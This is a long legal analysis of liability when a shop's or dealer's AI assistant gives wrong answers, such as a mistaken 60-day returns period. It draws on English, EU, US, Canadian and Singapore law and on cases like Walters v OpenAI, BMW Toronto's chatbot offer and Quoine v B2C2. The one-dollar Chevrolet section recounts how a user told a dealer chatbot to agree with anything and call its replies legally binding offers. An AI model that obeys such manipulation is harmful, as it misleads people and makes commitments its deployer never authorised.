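Courts sometimes find a common habit careless, so leaving a link unopened isn't reasonable merely because most users do it. Still, a rule that required users to open every link would defeat nearly all users' claims because of the citations, which make users more trusting. A deployer that adds citations to make its answers convincing has little ground to complain when a customer believes one.

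### Does a worse assistant owe less?

A reasonable reliance standard is awkward because trusting AI systems becomes less reasonable as people learn that they make mistakes. Providers of the systems with the worst reputations might therefore owe users the least.

The shop's assistant handles 10,000 returns questions a month. At a 1% error rate, the shop owes £2,400, as long as the customers who lost money reasonably relied on the assistant's answers. At a 20% error rate, customers lose £48,000. But if the assistant is by then notorious for its errors, a court might find that nobody could reasonably have believed it, and the shop would owe nothing.

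*A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (Gergen, 2018) describes a similar change in the US law of fraud. Courts used to ask whether the fraudster intended the victim to rely on the lie. Many now ask whether a reasonable person would have relied on it, which lets a fraudster escape liability by showing that only a fool would have believed him. Graduates of lower-ranked law schools lost most of their lawsuits over misleading employment statistics on this ground, before they could look for evidence of the schools' intent. English law has no such defence to fraud. However, Gergen is writing about deliberate or reckless lies, and there is a better case for protecting a careless speaker from a careless listener.

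*Walters* raises the same worry. Eric Goldman's blog points out that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is little point in bringing such cases. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the US think tank AEI, welcomes the incentives, arguing that developers now have reason to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists have reason to verify what they publish. Expecting verification makes sense for journalists, whose job includes checking, but shoppers have no such job.

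A customer can learn little about a particular answer from general knowledge about AI. She may have read that chatbots invent court cases and still sensibly expect a shop's own assistant to know the shop's returns period. Whether checking is worth her time also depends on the error rate. Suppose reading the returns page takes two minutes, worth 40p to her, and a wrong answer has a one-in-ten chance of costing her £240. With a 1% error rate, checking saves her 24p on average, which is less than her time is worth. With a 20% rate it saves her £4.80, and a sensible customer who knew the rate would check.

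A bad enough assistant can make reliance unreasonable, as the objection says. But customers rarely know the error rate, and the shop can measure it. If all 10,000 customers checked for themselves, they would spend time worth £4,000 every month looking for an error that one employee could find by testing the assistant.

The five elements can also conflict. A high error rate weakens the customer's case on reliance but strengthens it on carelessness, because if everyone knows the shop's assistant is bad, the shop presumably knows too. The stronger case on carelessness helps her only if weak reliance doesn't end the claim, and under some rules it does. *Negligent Misrepresentation in Minnesota*, on Aaron Hall's website, lists "primary assumption of risk" as a complete defence there, and a shop might argue that anyone who used its notoriously bad assistant had accepted the risk. Reducing damages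 works better than ending the claim. If a court held each customer of the bad assistant 20% responsible, the shop would still owe £38,400 of the £48,000.

The court in *Walters* refused to treat OpenAI as negligent merely because it knew ChatGPT could make mistakes. But a shop that has received six emails complaining about this particular answer knows much more. If it leaves the assistant telling coat buyers "60 days", a court could find it reckless, and a reckless false statement can count as fraud. Under *Besett*, the shop could not then defend itself by arguing that the customer could have opened the link.

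Public trust in AI may rise rather than fall. In *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, Tedone (2026) expects that users will check answers less as they trust AI more, despite disclaimers, and that courts may then find it harder to rule that a reasonable reader wouldn't take an answer as fact. A business with an excellent assistant would have fewer errors, but each would be harder to defend.

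The objection that the user should have opened the link remains mostly convincing for general-purpose assistants. These assistants answer questions on every subject, and their developers can't know most of the answers in advance and usually tell users to check. A user who loses money by relying on such an assistant's answer about a shop's returns policy would have trouble explaining why she didn't open the shop's own page.

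## When the assistant's words become part of the contract

The coat buyer can avoid much of the argument about the unopened link if "60 days" was a term of her contract, meaning a promise the shop made as part of the sale. She would then need to prove that the shop promised 60 days and that she returned the coat in time, but not that the shop was careless or that she was reasonable to rely on the answer.

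### How an answer becomes a promise

A contract needs an offer and a matching acceptance. An online sale in England usually goes like this:

1. The website shows the coat at £240, which is only an invitation to buy.
2. The customer asks about returns, and the assistant answers 60 days.
3. She places an order, which is the offer.
4. The shop accepts, often by confirming that it has sent the coat.

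To judge offer and acceptance, courts ask what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood, whatever the shop's managers privately intended. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a trading software case that draws heavily on English law, the Singapore Court of Appeal explained that without this rule nobody could depend on a contract, because the other side could escape it by revealing a mistake it had kept to itself.

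No employee needs to have seen the conversation, as under the North American electronic-transactions statutes. The Singapore judges cite a 2007 English case in which software priced insurance and issued policies automatically, and the insurers were bound by those policies even while unaware of them. But the insurers had set the software's criteria in advance, whereas a shop doesn't choose its assistant's exact words.

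Lawyers call a statement that informs a buyer without promising anything a mere representation. English courts distinguish these pre-sale statements from contract terms partly by asking who was better placed to know the truth. In *Oscar Chess v Williams* (1957), a private seller honestly described a 1939 car as a 1948 model because its registration book gave that year. The buyers were car dealers who could have checked, and the court held that he had promised nothing about its age. In *Dick Bentley v Harold Smith* (1965), the seller was the dealer. He told a customer that a car had done 20,000 miles since getting a new engine, when it had done about 100,000. The court held that his statement was a term.

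The shop is more like the second seller. It sets the returns period, so it is best placed to know it, and "you have 60 days to return it" describes what the shop itself will do. "Most items can go back within 60 days" would be a weaker basis for a claim.

### What the promise is worth

A promise can be worth more than a claim for a careless misstatement, as the example of the buyer who was abroad until day 44 shows. The table compares the two, ignoring any value the coat still has to her.

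| What the court finds | "60 days" was a promise | "60 days" was a careless misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| She would have met a 30-day deadline | £240 | £240 |
| The same, but she was 25% to blame for not opening the link | £240 | £180 |
| She would have bought the coat and missed the deadline anyway | £240 | Nothing |

The middle row reflects an English rule that a customer's carelessness doesn't normally reduce her claim under a promise the other side must keep regardless of fault.

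She may also be able to recover the full £240 by returning the coat, because English courts can undo a contract that a false statement induced. She would have to show that the assistant's answer influenced her decision to buy, and unless the shop lied, the court may award damages instead.

### Services and section 50

For services, UK law has largely removed the distinction between terms and representations. Under section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a consumer's contract for a service includes "anything that is said or written to the consumer" about the business or what it is selling, whether the statement comes from the business itself or from someone acting for it. The consumer must have taken it into account when deciding to enter the contract. (Section 50 also covers some statements made after that point.)

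The government's notes on section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 give the example of a customer who chooses a window fitter because he said he would fully finish the frames. If he only primes them and tells her to do the painting, he has broken the contract.

A flight is also a service, so if Jake Moffatt had bought the ticket as a consumer in the UK, the chatbot's answer about claiming within 90 days would probably have become a term of the contract, and the tribunal would not have needed to find carelessness. The airline's best defence would have been the page the chatbot linked to, because section 50 makes a statement subject to "anything that qualified it" that the trader said or wrote to the consumer "on the same occasion".

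The airline could argue that the passenger received the answer and the linked page together, because the link was inside the answer. The page was the airline's own text, written for passengers. The government's notes support reading a statement alongside the other information the trader gave. Since the nineteenth century, English law has also allowed tickets to bring in conditions printed elsewhere, as long as the ticket gives reasonable notice of them.

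The passenger has several replies:

- A qualification narrows a statement, as in "you can claim within 90 days, but only before you travel". The airline's page contradicted the answer.
- A passenger who never opened the page arguably received only its address. The government's notes describe a trader who "clearly qualified that information when giving it", and a bare link does not make the limit clear.
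- Section 9 of the same Act, on the quality of goods, lets a trader escape responsibility for a misleading public statement by correcting it publicly before the sale. Section 50 has no such wording. It requires the qualification to reach the consumer on the same occasion.

The EU's Court of Justice gave some support to the second reply in *Content Services* (2012), when it held that a business hadn't "given" customers information that was available only through a link. But that case concerned the written confirmation a customer must receive after buying, and the rules on information before a sale are looser.

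The passenger has the better argument if the link appears only as support for the answer, because readers will expect the page to agree with the answer. The airline's argument is much stronger if the assistant adds "different rules apply after you travel" beside the link or quotes the relevant sentence from the page.

### The rule for goods

Different sections of the Act apply to a coat, because it is goods rather than a service. Section 11 covers the description of goods. If the assistant tells the buyer that the coat is pure wool and it is actually polyester, she can reject it within 30 days, whatever the shop's returns policy.

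Section 12 covers other information that the law requires a trader to give before the sale. *Consumer contracts*, an official guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, lists the conditions of any after-sales services and commercial guarantees as part of this information. A shop's offer of change-of-mind returns may count as a commercial guarantee.

That argument depends on the definition of a commercial guarantee in the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, which UK law copied almost word for word. In the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2022), a guarantee can include requirements "not related to conformity", so it can apply when nothing is wrong with the goods. In *LACD* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a sportswear company gave a commercial guarantee when it promised to take back products if buyers weren't completely satisfied. It also held that buyers didn't have to prove their dissatisfaction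 objectively. UK courts can take that decision into account but needn't follow it.

Even if section 12 applies, it has no rule for choosing between the two figures the shop has provided. A change to the required information has no effect unless both sides expressly agree to it. The shop could argue that its page came first and that the assistant's 60 days was a change nobody agreed to. The customer could reply that 60 days was the only figure the shop had told her, so the page's figure would be the change.

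The remedy is also less generous than for a wrong description. According to *Consumer Rights Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), the consumer can recover some money but can't reject the goods because of the error. Section 19 limits this money to the costs the breach caused her, up to the price she paid. But the same section preserves ordinary contract remedies, including damages and an order to carry out the promise. She can still claim her £240, because returning a coat under a returns promise doesn't count as rejecting it.

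This could be more complicated if she also pays the shop £5 to gift-wrap the coat. The Act applies both its goods rules and its services rules to a mixed contract, and Willett, in *Provisions on services contracts in the CRA 2015*, confirms that the services chapter covers services supplied along with goods. Section 50 also covers statements about the trader, which the government's notes take to include statements about its trading practices. A returns policy is arguably a trading practice, so buying the gift-wrapping might bring the 60-day answer under section 50, though a court may well resist that result.

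She may not need either section, because "60 days" can be an ordinary express promise under the common law. The statutes mainly help when a trader argues that it was only giving information.

### The EU rule

Article 6(5) of the Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83/EU) makes the information that a trader must provide before a sale "an integral part" of the contract. The trader can't change it without the consumer's express agreement. The rule covers goods and services, but only in distance sales (such as online orders) and sales away from the trader's premises.

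The EU rule is also limited to a list of required information, whereas section 50 of the UK Act covers almost anything a trader tells a consumer about itself or its service. Germany applies the EU rule through section 312d of its Civil Code. A German customer who bought the coat online could therefore use the commercial guarantee argument too, with the advantage that German courts must follow *LACD*.

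### When the customer knows about the mistake

A customer can't hold a business to an offer that she knows it made by mistake. In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers of 30,000 hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per skin. There were about three skins to a pound, so the price was roughly a third of what they intended. The parties had earlier negotiated per skin, as was customary in the trade, and the court held that the buyer must have noticed the mistake.

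Lawyers call this unilateral mistake. The mistake has to concern a term, such as the price or the returns period. If the shop sells the coat cheaply because it wrongly expects a warm winter, the sale stands even if the customer knows the shop is wrong.

A customer who deliberately ignores an obvious mistake counts as knowing about it. The Singapore Court of Appeal also allows a court to set a contract aside if the customer didn't know about the mistake but should have, and engaged in some sharp practice. According to the judgment, English courts probably have no such power. An ordinary shopper has no reason to suspect a 60-day returns period, so the coat buyer's contract stands unless she had seen the real period.

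Even proving a mistake might not help the shop. If the whole sale is void, the shop gets its coat back and the customer gets her £240, which is what she asked for. The shop would instead need the sale to stand, but with a 30-day limit. English courts can sometimes correct a written contract in this way if one side knew of the other's mistake and kept quiet.

German law protects the party that made the mistake more. That party can cancel the contract even if the other side suspected nothing, provided that it acts promptly and compensates the other side for any loss from relying on the contract. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice let a seller cancel a €245 laptop sale because software had altered the €2,650 price that an employee had entered. A shop could compare its correct returns page to that employee's correct entry, though the comparison isn't exact because the assistant composes a new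 sentence instead of copying a figure.

### BMW Toronto's offer

In June 2026 BMW Toronto, a car dealer, tried to withdraw an offer its AI assistant had made. Zack Giacomelli, who faced a large repair bill on his 2021 BMW X3, asked whether the dealer would buy the car back. He exchanged texts with the assistant, "Quinn", which didn't disclose that it was an AI. Quinn offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan.

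The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports that Giacomelli asked for C$28,000. Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested that he come in to "lock in today at 3:30". Moments later an employee phoned to revoke the offer. The dealer valued the car at about C$20,000.

The sales manager told CBC News that a human employee's miscommunication had led Quinn to treat the sum Giacomelli owed as the sum the dealer would pay (Edelstein, *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, 2026). The dealer reinstated the C$27,162.79 offer after CBC contacted it. Giacomelli accepted immediately, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026).

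No court considered the case, though some websites have reported it as a court ruling. The word "forced" in Edelstein's headline is also misleading, since the dealer gave way to press attention.

If the case had gone to court, the dealer would first have argued that there was no contract yet. In Canadian common law, a counteroffer normally ends the original offer, so Giacomelli could no longer accept C$27,162.79 after asking for C$28,000. But Quinn's reply may have accepted the higher figure. A lawyer CBC consulted thought Giacomelli could reasonably believe that they had a deal, because Quinn had arranged a meeting to complete it. The dealer would have answered that "lock in" meant that nothing was final before 3:30.

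If there was a contract at C$28,000 and Giacomelli then sold the car elsewhere for C$20,000, he could claim the C$8,000 difference. If Quinn had only made a careless misstatement, Giacomelli would probably get nothing, because he learned the truth before acting on the misstatement.

The dealer could also have argued that Giacomelli should have noticed the mistake, since the offer matched his loan to the cent. This is not very convincing, because Quinn described the deal as "no money owing, and no cash back", which made the match look deliberate. Giacomelli also thought he was texting a person, and a private owner can't be expected to value a used car as accurately as a dealer.

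A Californian court might have been more sympathetic to the dealer. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper mistakenly advertised a used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. The buyer didn't know about the mistake, but the California Supreme Court still released the Jaguar dealer because holding it to the price would have been unconscionable. A business that knows its assistant makes mistakes would have more difficulty, since US law denies this relief to a party that knowingly took the risk, and enforcing a £240 refund would hardly be unconscionable anyway.

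BMW Toronto now has only humans present buyback offers. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) similarly recommends human approval before an assistant commits a dealer's money. But such a limit affects the contract only if customers can see it. "We could pay about C$27,000, subject to our manager's approval" is not yet an offer, but an unqualified figure may be one even if the dealer's internal rules require approval.

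### The one-dollar Chevrolet

In 2023 a user told the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer, to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. He then got it to agree to sell him a new Tahoe for $1. Landymore reports in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* that the chatbot called the $1 price "a legally binding offer" and added "no takesies backsies".

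Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) states that the deal was not binding. Neither article cites a ruling, but the conclusion is plainly right. The user had written the promise himself and couldn't have believed that the dealer meant it. Under US law, a party can usually escape a contract if the other side had reason to know of its mistake or was at fault in causing it, and both would have been true of this user.

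Giacomelli's request for C$28,000 was ordinary haggling. He didn't tell Quinn how to answer, and Quinn had already made the original offer. Cases between haggling and dictating the answer are harder. For example, a customer might see the 30-day limit and keep rephrasing her question until the assistant answers 60 days. She didn't write the answer, but her persistence suggests that she knows it is wrong.

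### Whose knowledge counts when software makes the contract

In these examples, a court can look at what the human customer knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, software on both sides made the contract.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied market prices. Orders on the exchange dried up. Its system then wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

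The seller was B2C2, whose software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The Singapore Court of Appeal held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, mainly because the two customers were not mistaken about a contract term. Both programs had worked as designed, and the customers' only mistake was assuming that the exchange would function properly.

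The court also considered what B2C2 knew. Because its software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the judges looked at what the director who wrote it knew from when he programmed it until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. He had included the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. In dissent, Jonathan Mance thought it important that any human watching would have realised something had gone badly wrong.

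The main reason could cause trouble for deployers. A shop whose assistant offers 60 days has arguably also made a mistaken assumption that its assistant would work, rather than a mistake about a term. The shop could reply that B2C2's program did exactly what its programmer intended, whereas nobody at the shop intended to offer 60 days.

The court's test for knowledge is hard to apply to a language model, which can answer the same question differently each time. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract without a human present. Suppose the coat buyer sends her own assistant to shop for her. The shop's assistant tells it that she has 60 days to return the coat, but the returns page gives a 30-day limit. Her assistant reads the page and buys the coat without telling her about the conflict.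 The assistant's developer doesn't know about the conflict either.

The law would usually treat what a human agent learned while shopping for her as her own knowledge. There is a good case for applying the same rule to an AI assistant, since otherwise customers could benefit from obvious errors by letting software do the reading. The answer is easier if she told her assistant to find shops that misquote their own policies and buy from them. Under the Singapore test, she couldn't hold the shop to its mistake, because she set out to exploit it.

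## Reading conflicting texts against the party that wrote them

Even if "60 days" became part of the coat buyer's contract, the contract may also contain the conflicting 30-day limit. Shops often ask customers to accept their terms at checkout, and those terms may include the returns page. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), an English case about an online lottery game, the Court of Appeal held that a trader must take reasonable steps to bring its terms to a consumer's attention, and that a hyperlink can be enough even if the consumer never clicks it.

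Courts read an ambiguous contract text against the party that supplied it, a rule called contra proferentem (Latin for "against the one who puts it forward"). This is the obvious rule to try, but it fits the coat example imperfectly because neither "60 days" nor "30 days" is ambiguous.

### How the rule works

Suppose the shop's only statement about returns is "You have 30 days to return it." A customer orders a coat on 1 March, receives it on 6 March and sends it back on 3 April, 33 days after ordering it but 28 days after delivery. A court would work through four questions.

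1. Is the sentence part of the contract? If not, there is no term to interpret.
2. Does it have more than one reasonable meaning? Here it does, since the 30 days could run from the order or from delivery. A far-fetched reading, such as 30 days of wear, doesn't count.
3. Do the other rules of interpretation settle the meaning? If the shop's terms measure every other period from delivery, this one probably runs from delivery too.
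4. If doubt remains, who supplied the words? The shop did, so the period runs from delivery and she is in time.

The standard US version of this rule is section 206 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*. When words have more than one reasonable meaning, courts generally prefer the one that works against the party who supplied them "or from whom a writing otherwise proceeds". According to vLex's *Construction Against The Draftsman*, New York courts use the rule only after every other aid to interpretation has failed, mainly for standard forms and ambiguous offers.

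UK and EU consumer law is more generous to consumers. Under section 69 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, if a term in a consumer contract could have different meanings, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails. The section has no requirement about who wrote the term. Article 5 of the EU's Directive 93/13 has a similar rule for written terms that the consumer did not individually negotiate. English courts now give contra proferentem very little weight in contracts between businesses of equal bargaining power.

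Both consumer rules have an exception for proceedings to ban a term. Without it, a trader could defend a misleading clause by pointing to the reading that most favours customers, and keep using the clause against customers who didn't know about that reading.

### Lamps Plus v. Varela

The US Supreme Court took a narrow view of contra proferentem in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). Frank Varela worked for Lamps Plus, a lighting company that a hacker had tricked into handing over employees' tax information. He sued on behalf of himself and his colleagues, but he had signed an agreement to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing instead of a court. The agreement didn't make clear whether employees could arbitrate as a group. A federal appeals court read it against Lamps Plus and allowed a group claim.

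The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. It called contra proferentem a rule of "last resort", according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Supreme Court Affirms the Necessity of Express Authorization for Class Arbitration*. The majority reasoned that federal law allows group arbitration only if the parties agreed to it, and that the rule can't show they did because it applies only when nobody can tell what they agreed. Justice Elena Kagan dissented. She called the rule "as even-handed as contract rules come", as quoted by SCOTUSblog, because it would equally have helped Lamps Plus if Varela had written the agreement.

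The decision leaves the rule in place for ordinary questions, such as when a returns period starts. But if the shop's 100 misinformed customers a month were in the US and its terms had a similarly unclear arbitration clause, the decision could force each of them to bring a separate claim over one coat, and few would bother.

### Chat answers as consumer notices

Section 69 also covers "consumer notices", which need not be contract terms. The CMA's *Unfair contract terms* (2026), a draft of its guidance, describes these as including any announcement or other communication, written or not, that a trader can reasonably be assumed to intend a consumer to see or hear. A sign in a shop is its example. (The final version came out in July. A&O Shearman's *UK CMA publishes updated guidance on unfair contract terms* (2026) notes that the CMA had not planned to change its reading of the law in substance.)

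A chat answer about returns easily fits that description. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* also requires the notice to concern rights or obligations between the trader and the consumer, or to purport to limit the trader's liability. The shop's own assistant meets this condition when it tells a customer how long she has to return a coat. A general-purpose assistant that describes the same shop's policy probably doesn't, because the returns period isn't a matter between the user and the company that runs the assistant.

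Treating an assistant's reply as a notice helps the customer only to establish what the reply means. Suppose that a week after buying the coat, she asks whether she can still return it, and the assistant replies, "Yes, you have another month." This could mean four weeks or a calendar month, and section 69 would give her the longer period. But the reply came after the sale, so she would need another rule to hold the shop to it.

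### Two clear texts

Joan Parker-Grennan's case shows why section 69 probably can't be used to choose between 60 and 30. She paid £5 to play Camelot's game and won £10. Because of a coding error, her screen also showed a pair of matching number 1s, with a prize of £1 million. The on-screen instructions were to match any of the winning numbers to win a prize. Camelot's game procedures required the matching numbers to flash, which the 1s did not do, and its rules gave those procedures priority over the instructions.

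Her lawyer argued that consumer law overrode Camelot's order of priority, so that the text more favourable to the consumer prevailed. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the rule, in an earlier version identical to section 69, resolves doubts about what a single term means and doesn't rank one term above another. The judges didn't need this point to decide the case, since they had found that she won only £10 on any reading of the contract. But the High Court had reached the same view in 2021, so another judge would probably follow it.

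The coat buyer could try to avoid this problem by arguing that the answer and the linked page are one text, which is ambiguous because it contradicts itself. She has some support in US law. Section 206 covers an unclear "promise or agreement" as well as an unclear term, and section 202, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, requires courts to read all the writings in one transaction together.

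The argument for reading conflicting texts against the party that wrote them works best when the customer sees both return periods at once. If the assistant writes "You have 60 days to return it" and quotes "Coats: 30 days" from the cited page below that, a sensible reader wouldn't know which applied. If the assistant gives only a link, the customer sees one figure and has no doubt for a court to resolve.

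Reading the texts together could also hurt the coat buyer. A court that does so will first try to make them consistent, and may decide that 60 days is the general period and 30 days the exception for coats. In a shipping example from the Restatement, a printed term gives a vessel its "turn in loading", and a handwritten one requires it to be "loaded promptly". Read together, they mean that the vessel waits its turn and is then loaded promptly. The buyer is usually better off treating the assistant's answer as a separate promise with a clear meaning.

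### An express order of priority

Some contracts state which document prevails in a conflict. The High Court's *Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited* (2025) shows how such a clause differs in function from section 69.

In October 2020 Corrine Durber spun a jackpot wheel on Paddy Power's gambling website. It stopped at the Monster Jackpot of £1,097,132.71, but the company paid her only £20,265.14 because its random number generator had selected the smaller Daily Jackpot. Someone had swapped the two labels in the software. Under the rules of the game, players spun the wheel "to determine" which jackpot they would win. A clause elsewhere, in 45 pages of terms, made the company's server records definitive if they differed from the screen.

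The judge tried to reconcile the two texts and couldn't. He then applied Paddy Power's priority clause, which put the rules of each game above the clause about server records. He did not rely on section 69 to make that choice.

The judge applied section 69 to a different clause, which excluded liability for "systems or communications errors". That phrase could be read to include or exclude a person's mistake in labelling the prizes. Another clause of the same terms listed human errors separately, and the judge adopted the reading that favoured the player. The BBC's *Gardener wins case against Paddy Power over £1m prize* reports that she was entitled to the full jackpot.

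A shop with an AI assistant might have a better argument on that last point. Nobody at the shop typed "60 days", so "systems error" describes the mistake more naturally than it described Paddy Power's.

### Conflicts without a priority clause

If the contract has no priority clause, courts fall back on general preferences. Each side in the coat example can use most of them.

| Preference | For 60 days | For 30 days |
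|---|---|---|
| Specific over general | She asked about this coat | The page has a rule for coats |
| Individual over standard | The assistant wrote the answer for her | Nobody at the shop negotiated it |
| Later over earlier | The answer came after the page | She accepted the page at checkout, after the answer |

The Restatement prefers specific language because people often write general statements without thinking of the exceptions. If the assistant applied a general 60-day rule to a coat, it made much the same mistake, which supports the shop's case. But the customer had asked about one particular coat, so "You have 60 days to return it" is at least as specific as the page's rule for all coats. If she had asked "What is your returns period?", the page would be more specific than the answer, and 30 days should prevail.

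The second preference is for words that the parties negotiated or added separately. In another Restatement example, a company's agent types a letter that begins "We offer" on office stationery. Print at the bottom of the stationery makes all contracts subject to head office approval. If a jury finds that the printed words weren't part of the letter, the court will let that finding stand. The assistant's answer resembles the typed letter, and the returns page resembles the print.

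However, typed words usually deserve more weight than printed ones because someone typed them with this deal in mind, and no employee had the coat buyer in mind when the assistant answered her. A German court would face the same difficulty under section 305b of the Civil Code, which gives individual agreements priority over standard terms. The customer would argue that the assistant answered her specific question. The shop would reply that an answer isn't an agreement, and that its assistant gives everybody much the same answer.

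The order of events may decide the case. If she bought the coat without accepting any further terms, the answer was the shop's last statement about returns. But if she ticked a box at checkout accepting the returns page, the page is arguably the final version, though a court might hesitate to let a routine tick override a direct answer to her question. The preferences favour 60 days if she asked about this coat and nothing at checkout contradicted the answer, so she could win without contra proferentem.

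### Why courts read against the drafter

*Joyner v. Adams* (1987), a North Carolina decision included in Open Casebook, gives three reasons for the rule. The party that chose the words probably looked after its own interests, was more likely to know that the words were unclear, and may have left them unclear on purpose.

The first and last reasons hardly fit the coat example. An assistant that doubles the returns period doesn't serve the shop's interests, and the shop gains nothing by confusing itself. The remaining reason is stronger, because the shop can catch such errors more easily than the customer.

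The rule also gives the drafter a reason to disclose information. Suppose the page gives customers "30 days" to return a coat without saying when the period starts. Each year, ten customers return a coat more than 30 days after ordering but within 30 days of delivery, and each refund costs the shop £80 after it resells the coat. If courts read the page in the shop's favour, the shop saves £800 a year and has no reason to clarify the wording. If they read it in the customer's favour, the shop has to pay the £800 unless it adds "from the date of your order". Adding those words takes almost no effort, and customers then know the deadline before they buy. Contract scholars call this kind of rule a penalty default, because it puts the party with the information at a disadvantage until that party discloses it.

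Both economic arguments also apply to two clear texts that conflict. They would support a broader rule that when a trader's contract with a consumer contains two conflicting figures, the one that favours the consumer prevails. This rule, unlike one under which the answer always binds, would also protect a customer when the page is more generous than the answer. The danger is that customers would search a large website for outdated pages. Limiting the rule to statements that are already part of the contract would exclude most of those pages. On the Court of Appeal's reading, though, section 69 doesn't go this far, so the broader rule would probably need new legislation.

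### Objections

A deployer might object that nobody chose the generated words. In *Joyner*, a landlord and a developer, both experienced in property, negotiated an unclear rent clause at length. The court refused to read it against the developer without evidence that the developer had chosen the wording. It also held that the trial judge should first have asked whether either side had reason to know what the other meant.

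But the reason for refusing was that both sides had shaped the clause and could have changed it. The coat buyer could not shape or change the shop's answer. Section 206 also covers a party from whom the writing "otherwise proceeds", which fits well with a shop whose assistant wrote the answer. Under section 69, it doesn't matter who chose the words.

Sometimes the user's prompt shapes the answer. If the coat buyer types "I get 60 days on this, right?" and the assistant replies "Yes", she supplied the figure. But the shop supplied the "Yes", and she asked to find out whether the figure was right. A user who dictates the whole reply, as in the one-dollar Chevrolet case, is its real author, so section 206 doesn't help him. Section 69 has no authorship test, but he would still lose under it because he knows the dealer doesn't mean what the reply says.

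BMW Toronto's texts fall between these cases. Zack Giacomelli proposed the price, but the dealer wrote the unclear words "sounds reasonable". They could mean "we accept" or "let's discuss it", and if a court found both readings reasonable, contra proferentem would favour acceptance.

Deployers might also respond with vague answers, such as "Return periods vary, so please check our policy." Customers would then lose the 99% of answers that were correct along with the 1% that were wrong. How deployers would respond is guesswork, but contra proferentem gives them little reason to be vague, since it penalises only unclear answers. "Coats usually have around 30 days" invites a dispute that "Coats must reach us within 30 days of delivery" would prevent. The risk is greater under the broader rule, because a shop could lose even if its answer was clear. Even then, an assistant that never answers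 questions would be of little use to a shop that wants to save staff time and sell coats.

The case for reading both texts against one party is weakest when a third party wrote the cited source. Say the shop's assistant tells the customer that the coat is machine washable and links to the manufacturer's page, which says "dry clean only". The shop didn't write both texts, so it can't fairly be blamed for the inconsistency. That doesn't help the shop much, because the manufacturer's page isn't automatically part of the shop's contract with the customer, and "machine washable" may be the only washing instruction in that contract. If the assistant instead copies an unclear instruction from the manufacturer, a US court could still read it against the shop, since section 206 applies to the party who supplies the words, even if someone else wrote them first.

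## Entire-agreement clauses and warnings that AI makes mistakes

A business can try to settle in advance which of its texts prevails. Suppose the coat buyer talks to the assistant on Monday and orders on Tuesday, when she ticks a box accepting terms that include an entire-agreement clause: "These terms are the entire agreement between us and replace anything we told you earlier." The shop may also have put "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window.

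### How the clause affects an earlier answer

Leaving aside the extra protection that consumers have, an English court would reason like this:

1. Without the clause, Monday's answer could be a collateral warranty, meaning a promise that one side makes alongside the main contract to persuade the other to enter it.
2. By accepting the clause, the buyer agrees that such promises have no contractual force unless the terms repeat them.
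3. The terms give 30 days for coats, so she can't claim under a 60-day promise.
4. The assistant still told her something untrue, and she still bought the coat because of it. Her claim for misrepresentation survives unless the terms also deal with that.

In *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court quotes an earlier judge as saying that the purpose of entire-agreement clauses is to stop people from "threshing through the undergrowth" of old negotiations for a chance remark that nobody remembers properly. That reason is weaker when the remark is in a chat, because the shop can usually look up the transcript.

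A standard clause also doesn't affect separate agreements. If the assistant had offered to buy the customer's old coat for £30, she could probably still hold the shop to that. But "60 days" changes the effect of the sale itself, so the clause applies to it.

In *AXA Sun Life v Campbell Martin* (2011), the insurer AXA sued four of its representatives, who replied that it had drawn them into their contracts with false statements and promises. Under AXA's clause, the agreement would "supersede any prior promises, agreements, representations, undertakings or implications". Allen & Overy's *Misrepresentations not covered by entire agreement clause* reports that all parties accepted that this covered earlier promises. But the Court of Appeal held that AXA could still be liable for misrepresentation, because the word "representations" appeared only in a list of words about what the parties had agreed.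 To exclude that liability, a business has to do so clearly, for example by having the other side confirm that it relied on no representations.

The clause makes the claim harder for a buyer who would have met the 30-day deadline, but she can still seek £240 for the misrepresentation. The shop can now argue about the unopened link and try to prove that it had reasonable grounds for its answer. The buyer who was abroad until day 44 loses her whole claim, because she had one only if the answer was a promise.

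A shop can also lose the benefit of a clause by misdescribing it. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), a customer took a wedding dress to a cleaner's and asked why she had to sign a form. The shop assistant told her that it excluded liability for damage to beads and sequins, when it actually excluded liability for all damage. The dress came back stained, and the cleaner couldn't rely on the form. So if the coat buyer asks whether the checkout terms change what she has heard about returns, and the AI assistant answers no, the shop probably can't use its clause against her.

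### Promising not to have relied on an answer

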